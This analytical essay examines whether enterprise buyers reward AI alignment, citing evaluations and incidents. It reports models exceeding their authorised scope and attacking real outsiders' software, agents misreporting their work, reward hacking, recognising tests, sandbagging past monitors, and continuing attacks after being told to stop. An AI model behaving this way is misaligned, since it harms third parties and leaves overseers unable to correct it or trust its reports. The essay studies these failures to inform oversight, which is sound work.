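A developer can spread the cost of better training over all its customers. If accurate self-reporting raised its chance of keeping $10 billion of revenue by one percentage point, the improvement would be worth $100 million in expected revenue. Vendors are in the best position to show developers that accurate reporting affects sales, because they can run the same tests on several models before choosing one. Losing a large vendor over falsified reports would give a developer a much clearer reason to act than another question on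 a customer's form.

### The data rule that customers changed

Customers changed Anthropic's terms in 2026. Its 30-day retention rule overrode zero-retention agreements that some customers had negotiated, with no way to opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

Anthropic then designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data themselves. It discussed the design with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that counts as important to the global financial system. Some of their objections to letting another supplier hold their data were practical. Anthropic explains that this means notifying their own customers and updating contracts. Storage in an account the company already uses avoids much of that work. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

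Competition probably helped. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer in August, less than a month before Anthropic revealed its plan, so customers who disliked Anthropic's rule could threaten to switch. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the rule among several possible reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much revenue the rule cost.

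A privacy officer can read a retention rule before signing and block the purchase, an advantage that a demand for accurate self-reporting lacks. Under the new system, the customer can also check part of the promise, because the customer holds the stored files.

However, Anthropic states that none of the system's optional controls "change model behavior".

Other products for large customers also change how the customer manages the model or its data, and a developer can add them without retraining the model. Anthropic offers HIPAA-ready services, specifies which configurations hospitals can use with its most capable models, and provides compliance records. OpenAI offers regional data storage and charges extra for it with newer models.

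### What changed training

Developers also changed their training in 2026, but they cited their own safety and security problems as the reason. OpenAI began training models to stay within their permissions after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its prospectus (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*).

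Neither case is direct evidence that a customer's requirement changed training or a release. Customers may still have had an indirect influence. A developer whose agents break into another company has good reason to worry about what banks will think, and developers rarely publish all their reasons for a training decision. Convincing evidence would be, for example, a developer's account of how it retrained a model because the model had failed a bank's test.

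Customers' spending gives developers a much clearer reason to release new models quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. The cost *C* of better self-reporting therefore includes engineers' salaries and, if the work delays a release by two months, two months of sales of the new model.

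Customers may still care about behaviour. Some may buy a newer model because it follows instructions more reliably, but the revenue figure combines their spending with that of customers who want better code or faster answers.

### Large customers and few suppliers

Enterprise customers as a group are too important for developers to ignore. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 brought at least $10 million. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

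Most individual customers have much less power. Anthropic's revenue over those twelve months was about $35 billion, so a bank that spent $10 million provided roughly 0.03% of it, and a typical hospital would provide far less. If such a customer demanded a change in training, Anthropic could lose the account with no noticeable effect on its financial results.

Customers can gain power by acting together, as the banks did over data retention. JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers was partly an appeal for other companies to do the same with security. Shared questionnaires can help too, because a vendor has more reason to build a feature when many buyers ask for the same one. But they also let a vendor write one unsupported answer and send it to everyone. Buyers would gain more by sharing test results, since a vendor could then lose many sales over a problem that one buyer found.

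Regulatory supervision also strengthens a bank's bargaining position. A vendor may suspect that an ordinary customer will drop a demand in return for a large enough discount, but a bank that has to show its examiners what an agent did is more likely to keep insisting on it.

Dependence on a supplier weakens buyers' bargaining position. In a poll of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day, ITPro reports. According to The Indian Express, a group of customers that spent $100 on Anthropic's Claude a year earlier would now spend about $900. Anthropic is unlikely to believe a threat to leave from a customer whose spending has grown that fast.

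Customers can switch between AI developers easily enough to affect prices. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Yeni Şafak notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long. Competition works well on price because every customer can compare prices, but very few can compare how often two models give a false account of their work.

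### Purchases that skip the review

A buyer's demand has no effect on a sale if nobody checks that the product meets it before the company starts using the product. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a February poll of 500 American technology industry leaders. They said 52% of AI projects run by individual departments lacked formal approval or oversight, and 85% said their company put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting.

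In the earlier example of the vendor whose customers test self-reporting in a pilot, the real feature cost the vendor $600,000 and was worth $800,000 to it. If 52% of the customers skipped the test, the feature would be worth only about $415,000, and the vendor would be better off claiming to have it without building it. So careful buyers may miss out on a better product because other buyers are in a hurry.

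EY's figure covers internal projects as well as purchases, and technology companies may be less cautious than banks. EY also sells advice on managing AI, so it benefits when executives worry about oversight. But the IBM survey had similar results. When deployment outpaced governance, 56% of executives said they continued within agreed risk limits, while only about a third waited.

Buyers say they care about control. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. In the survey, 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible. Yet 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of that group said their company needed a more effective approach to approving and monitoring AI. Better tools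 could satisfy both wishes if they made reviews faster and more thorough. Otherwise, a manager with a deadline has to choose between speed and thoroughness, and the vendor gets paid sooner if the manager chooses speed.

### Buyers who want fewer interruptions

Many buyers want agents that ask for permission less often, because approvals take staff time. A vendor can therefore win customers by removing approval steps.

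Interrupting users less often doesn't necessarily make an agent less safe. In Anthropic's own study, the automated checker that replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Buyers may also pay for better monitoring because it lets them drop some approvals. In EY's survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of this group, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others.

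The better-equipped organisations also seemed to be better at containing mistakes. Among those that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the other organisations that reported one. But the better-equipped group was only 6% of the sample, or about 105 organisations, and all of them assessed their own performance. EY also warns that the results show correlation rather than causation. For example, an organisation with good monitoring may also employ more careful people.

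If the pattern is real, monitoring is easier to sell than restraint. A vendor can tell a bank that its monitoring will save 2,000 hours of approvals a year. The benefit of an agent's reluctance to exceed its authority is harder to quantify, and a buyer might even see that reluctance as a fault if the agent keeps stopping to ask.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A buyer can also pressure a developer to remove restrictions that the developer considers necessary, as the US Department of Defense did with Anthropic.

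The US defence department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wouldn't accept those two bans. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

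The Pentagon argues that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates. The argument is serious because a commander needs to know that a tool won't refuse an order halfway through an operation. Anthropic replies that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. The Pentagon could also have bought another company's model without declaring Anthropic a risk.

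Courts have disagreed about the two designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck one down as "illegal and baseless". She found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the department's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology works (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). She didn't require the department to keep buying Claude.

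On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does rather than why, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

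Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in effect unless a court decides otherwise.

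The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. On the same day, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two bans in Anthropic's petition, but Michael may have been describing Anthropic's terms before it offered to relax them.

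By Anthropic's own account, a customer persuaded it to give up most of its restrictions on military use. Anthropic kept the last two even though its contract was worth up to $200 million, and it says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Based on the revenue formula alone, we would probably have expected it to give those up too. Developers sometimes keep a restriction that loses them money, but a competitor without it can then take the contract.

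The department's demand also put much more pressure on its supply chain than a bank's usually does. A bank that dislikes a model can stop buying products that use it, but the department could make its contractors stop using Claude in their defence work, even if their own security teams considered it the safest model available.

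## Which alignment properties do buyers leave unpriced, and why?

Buyers tend not to price alignment properties, such as how often a model exceeds its authority or whether it behaves the same way outside a test, when there is little evidence to compare models on them. Without that evidence, a defence contractor that thought Claude was the safest model available would have trouble proving it to the Pentagon.

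### Seven properties and the demands that miss them

The table pairs each of seven alignment-relevant properties with the closest buyer demand. The ratings are judgements, because vendors don't publish how much business they win or lose over an agent's behaviour.

| Property | Usual demand | What the demand rewards | What it misses | Rating and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope adherence | Access limits and guardrail warranties | Narrow permissions | How the agent uses the access it still has | Partly priced: some oversteps appear in the buyer's own records |
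| Acceptance of correction and shutdown | A stop control | A switch that works | Whether the agent drops a plan when told to | Partly priced: buyers can test the switch more easily than the agent's response to correction |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Security tests | Defences against known attacks | New attacks | Partly priced: the buyer is often the victim, and can test for it |
| Honest reporting of work done | Audit logs | A complete record | Whether the agent's own account matches the record | Unpriced: few buyers compare the two |
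| Absence of reward hacking | Performance targets | High scores | Whether the agent did the work behind the score | Unpriced: cheating can raise the score |
| Same conduct when unobserved | A pilot or a certificate | Good behaviour in tests | Behaviour after the tests | Unpriced: buyers can't tell whether the agent recognised the test |
| Absence of hidden aims | A general assurance, if anything | A confident answer | Whether the answer is true | Unpriced: nobody has a reliable test |

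Buyers don't fully price any of the seven properties. They come closest with resistance to prompt injection, because a bank that loses money to a planted instruction will blame the vendor, and the bank's testers can plant their own instructions during the pilot. But the testers can plant only the kinds they know about, and attackers keep inventing new ones.

A stop control is useful because it cuts off the agent's access whether or not the agent cooperates. Accepting correction is a different property. For example, an employee might tell an agent to leave a customer's account alone after it has spent an hour on a plan that involves the account. A pilot made up of short, successful tasks doesn't test whether the agent would comply.

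Buyers can even favor an agent because it reward hacks. For example, two agents might each receive 100 support requests in a pilot. The first solves 85 and passes the other 15 to staff. The second solves 80 and closes the other 20 without solving them. A buyer that counts closed requests will choose the second agent, because it closed 100 requests and the first closed 85.

A hidden aim is a goal that an agent pursues and conceals. For example, a purchasing agent might steer orders to one supplier while presenting each choice as neutral. A buyer could ask the vendor whether its agent has any hidden aims, but every vendor would say no, and most would have no way to check whether that was true.

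### Models differ in whether they stay in scope

Buyers would lose little by ignoring these properties if all models behaved alike. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found large differences between them.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would attack outsiders to finish difficult hacking challenges. Each challenge named the networks the model was allowed to attack. In most, the model began with notes on a long series of failed attempts and appeared to have internet access. Other AI models simulated the systems' responses, so no real system was at risk. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

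Without being asked, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The true rates may be higher because some runs ended before the model had finished.

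Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most, it carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," Astra still attacked in 4 of 49 runs (8%). A buyer can add the same sentence to its own agent's instructions for free, but 8% is a high failure rate for such a plain rule.

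Astra also asked for permission in 82% of its runs on those ten scenarios. It always received the same automated reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better, but it only helps if a person answers. A company that lets software answer its agent's questions could authorise an action that no employee has read about.

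In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the same test for eight models. Anthropic developed the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI developed the others.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
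| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it predicted the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same disposition might have gone ahead, so a buyer shouldn't take GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate as a sign of restraint. The reasons given for the models' behavior come from their written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

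These percentages come from an almost impossible hacking challenge with safeguards switched off. A bank's customer-service agent won't face those conditions, so the bank can't use the percentages to predict how often its agent will overstep. But the rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ 200-fold, and a vendor could replace one with the other without changing its SOC 2 report.

### Ordinary office work

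Agents also mishandle information in routine work that involves no hacking. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, handling a refund and writing public help pages. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each model. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute.

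In one task, a customer with a delayed laptop order demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent isn't allowed to share. Two of the models did everything the task required in all of Singapore's runs, but also broke at least one data-handling rule each time. The third model broke none but scored about three percentage points lower on correctness. A buyer that measured only correctness would have rejected the one model that kept the information confidential.

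The study also found agents whose reports didn't match their actions. One agent recognised that it mustn't tell a customer about the company's internal warnings about them, disclosed the warnings anyway, and then reported that it hadn't. Another said it had paid for flights while the payment page was still open, and added them to the user's calendar. A third wrote to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, but attached nothing.

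The first of these would be especially hard for a manager to catch. The agent's report refers to the right policy and describes the right decision, so a manager who read only the report would think the case had gone well.

Honesty also varies between models from the same developer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. But Astra did worse than Sol on AISI's test of scope adherence. A vendor choosing between them would have to decide which property its customers need more, and buyers may not reward it for either.

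Cheating rates differ less between models. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, models must find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules of the exercise. The Decoder reports that all five models AISI examined tried to cheat, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%, close enough to GPT-5.4's that the difference could be chance. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the supply-chain test but cheated in 11.4% of runs here, so a good result on one property doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

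AISI has people read the transcripts so that cheating doesn't inflate its estimates of what models can do. Few buyers will read hundreds of transcripts after a pilot. If they count a cheated task as a success, they will overestimate the agent's ability as well as its honesty.

### Buyers can't observe the property

An agent may be wrong about how it would behave, even though asking it is the simplest way to find out. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues later resumed that run in a simulation. They edited the notes the model keeps when a task grows too long for its memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and not part of the exercise.

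With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is weak evidence about how the model responds to a direct order, because instructions usually come from a user or the system's settings rather than the model's own notes. The result is still worrying for anyone who expects an agent to accept correction halfway through a task.

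Five other models also attacked in situations where their answers to questions described an attack as harmful. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question. A vendor could therefore question its model, get excellent answers, and honestly pass them on to a buyer, who would learn little from them about how the agent behaves.

The model's reasoning can also mislead a reader. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing the task, but they had no access to the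 training records that could confirm this.

Evaluation awareness can also make a test result misleadingly good. Let *r* be the rate at which an agent misbehaves when it takes a task to be real, and *a* the share of tests that it recognises as tests of its conduct. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then

measured rate = *r* × (1 − *a*)

An agent that misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, will have a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% if it recognises 80% of tests. If the next version recognises 96% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, so it looks five times safer even though it still misbehaves in 5% of real tasks.

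Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attacked, but AISI can't rule out that this was because they recognized the test. They mentioned that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

A model can also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing is real. Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with a real target. But its reasons were not always sound. It once miscounted a 64-character code as 63 characters and took this as proof of fabrication. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said that a real person was simulated.

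Hidden aims are harder still to observe, because an agent that had one would also have a reason to do well in tests. Futurum Group reports that, under adversarial testing, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect it. This doesn't show that Astra has a hidden aim, but it means a clean result from such a monitor can't reassure a buyer much.

Buyers can avoid some of these problems with acceptance tests, which an agent must pass before the buyer pays for it. The tests should use the buyer's own tasks, because an agent is less likely to realise it is being tested when handling a routine refund than when facing an elaborate trap. In the Singapore–Korea study, agents openly mentioned being in a test in only one of the 12 tasks, a flight booking on an awkward website.

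A buyer could also copy the study's method. For each task, the institutes wrote five to 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email contained a password. A language model answered them from the record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's summary. People who checked a sample of its answers agreed with 99.3% of them in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. A hospital could check hundreds of runs this way and have its staff review only the doubtful ones.

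Acceptance tests are much worse at finding rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in 0.3% of runs, the rate for Mythos 5.1 in AISI's test, a buyer would need about 1,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. With 100 runs, the chance is 26%. An agent may also recognise a test without writing that down, so a buyer who tests with routine tasks can't be sure the agent took them for real work.

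### No test that everyone accepts

A buyer comparing how well Astra and Sol stay within their authority would find opposite results. OpenAI describes Astra as better at this and found that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In AISI's test, however, Astra exceeded its scope more than four times as often as Sol.

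Both results could be right. A model might stay within its boundaries in everyday work and cross them when every permitted route has failed. OpenAI knows more about how people use its models, while AISI has less reason to want a flattering result. A bank should probably give more weight to tests that resemble its own use, but it should also ask what the agent does when it can't finish a task, since that will happen at a bank too.

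Careful evaluators can get different results even when they use the same tasks. The Singapore and Korean institutes agreed on the tasks and the scoring questions but built their test systems separately. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. If a contract had required a score of 50%, the model would have passed Singapore's test and failed Korea's.

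Specialists are still working on common methods for measuring AI. An international network of government evaluators met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss best practice and open questions, according to AISI's publications list. A buyer that writes "the agent must stay within scope" into a contract today therefore also has to write a test for that requirement and persuade the vendor to accept it.

Without an accepted test, a vendor can, without lying, publish only the results that make its product look best. For example, it could run ten respectable tests and publish only the three on which its agent did well.

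Buyers could reduce this problem by sharing their results. One bank that runs 100 tests will probably miss a failure that occurs in 0.3% of runs, but ten banks that each run 100 tests and pool the results have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The ten banks would have to use nearly the same test, or they could mistake differences between their systems for differences between agents. They would also need contracts that let them share their results, and a vendor with a weak product will resist those terms. A bank may also prefer to let the others do the testing and read the results for free.

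A shared test also becomes less useful as developers learn what is in it, because they can train a model to do well on those tasks without making it more careful elsewhere. The banks could keep some of the tasks secret and replace them regularly, but a vendor that failed a secret test could fairly complain if nobody would show it what went wrong.

### The harm falls on outsiders

A buyer has less reason to pay for an agent's good behaviour when its bad behaviour harms someone else. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security. An organisation harmed by an agent it didn't buy usually has no payment to withhold or contract to refuse to renew. It can complain, sue or call the police, but only after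 the harm has occurred.

The people affected by AISI's own accident in July were outsiders too. AISI says it was comparing seven models over 122 runs on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, but hadn't explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 actions intended to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI and GitHub, a code-sharing website, had to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

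AISI is partly responsible because its instructions were unclear, and a business would normally give its agent much less freedom. But the volunteers who maintain free software had no say in AISI's instructions or its choice of model.

Companies buying separately have little reason to pay to prevent harm to outsiders, even when prevention would cost less than the harm. In an invented example, 2,000 companies use an agent, and each company's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $5 million of damage to an outsider's systems. Outsiders can then expect two accidents and $10 million of damage a year. Each company's expected cost is only $5,000, even if it has to pay for every accident its agent causes, and it is close to zero if victims usually can't trace the accident to the company. The developer could prevent most of the damage with $3 million of work, but no single customer has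 a reason to pay that much.

Incident-notification duties would make harm to third parties more visible. A contract or a law could require a vendor to tell all its customers, as well as the victim, when its agent acts outside its authority. The usual clause covers only incidents that affect the customer who signed it. With the broader duty, a bank could stop buying an agent that had broken into a third party's systems, even if the agent had worked well for the bank.

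As with a bank's reporting clause, somebody has to notice the incident first. Järviniemi and colleagues discuss a separate incident at Anthropic in which Mythos 5's reasoning also led it to attack. Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged the incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. An agent that wrongly concludes it is doing nothing wrong can therefore get its actions past monitoring software.

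A notification duty can also put the most careful vendors at a disadvantage. One vendor might review 10,000 sessions and report eight incidents, while another reviews 500 and reports one. The first looks eight times worse, but its incident rate is lower (0.08% versus 0.2%). Buyers need to know how many sessions each vendor reviewed, and should be suspicious of a vendor that has never found an incident.

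Notification works only if customers care about harm to others. Some will, especially if they fear bad publicity or a lawsuit. But a customer that is happy with its agent and depends on it may read the notice and do nothing, so governments may have to make vendors or developers pay for the damage.

### The developer isn't party to the contract

The unpriced properties depend most on the developer's decisions about training and release, which a bank's contract with its vendor doesn't cover. The vendor can block a forbidden payment with ordinary software, but it can't easily stop a model from recognising when it is being tested.

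OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much depends on the developer. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release after internal tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

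This is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up or postpone revenue over scope adherence. The reported reason was OpenAI's own tests, so it doesn't show that buyers forced the decision, though customers may have influenced it indirectly. A bank's purchasing department couldn't have made the decision and would have had no right to see the test results.

In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards against risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had built a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to breach. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

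That test measured what the model can do when somebody asks it to attack. A buyer also needs to know whether OpenAI fixed the problem that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Safeguards against risky requests only partly address that problem, because an agent that exceeds its scope does so without being asked. This matters more now because a more capable model can do more damage when it exceeds its scope.

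Embedded evaluators could give buyers some of this information. They are outside experts who work within a developer, with access to its models and records. The three investigators did something similar during their six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. A permanent team could study failures before a release and watch how a model behaves in the developer's everyday work, where there are fewer cues that it is being tested.

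AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 shows the value of such access. AISI could read the model's full reasoning, and a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could study the unredacted transcripts. AISI arranged to share these transcripts with METR for independent review. Without that access, the researchers could hardly have found the gap between what the model said and what it did. But they couldn't establish the cause because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

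An evaluator who works at the developer's invitation has to worry about being invited back. The developer may also control what the evaluator can publish, so buyers may never see the findings. Buyers can also miss findings that are published only in a long technical document, since a purchasing manager is more likely to read the launch announcement. Socket, a security company, notes that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra left out unfavourable results from outside testers, although the longer technical document included them.

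A law can require a developer to undergo an outside audit and publish the results, even if the developer has no contract with the bank, hospital or person whose software its agent attacked. A legally required audit is therefore the most direct way to address the gap in the contract.

An audit's usefulness to buyers depends largely on what the law requires the auditor to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety policy could approve a company whose policy commits it to very little, much as a SOC 2 auditor can approve a vendor whose agent misreports its work. Measuring how often a model exceeds its authority would be more useful to buyers, but it would require a test evaluators accept and audits frequent enough to keep up with new models.
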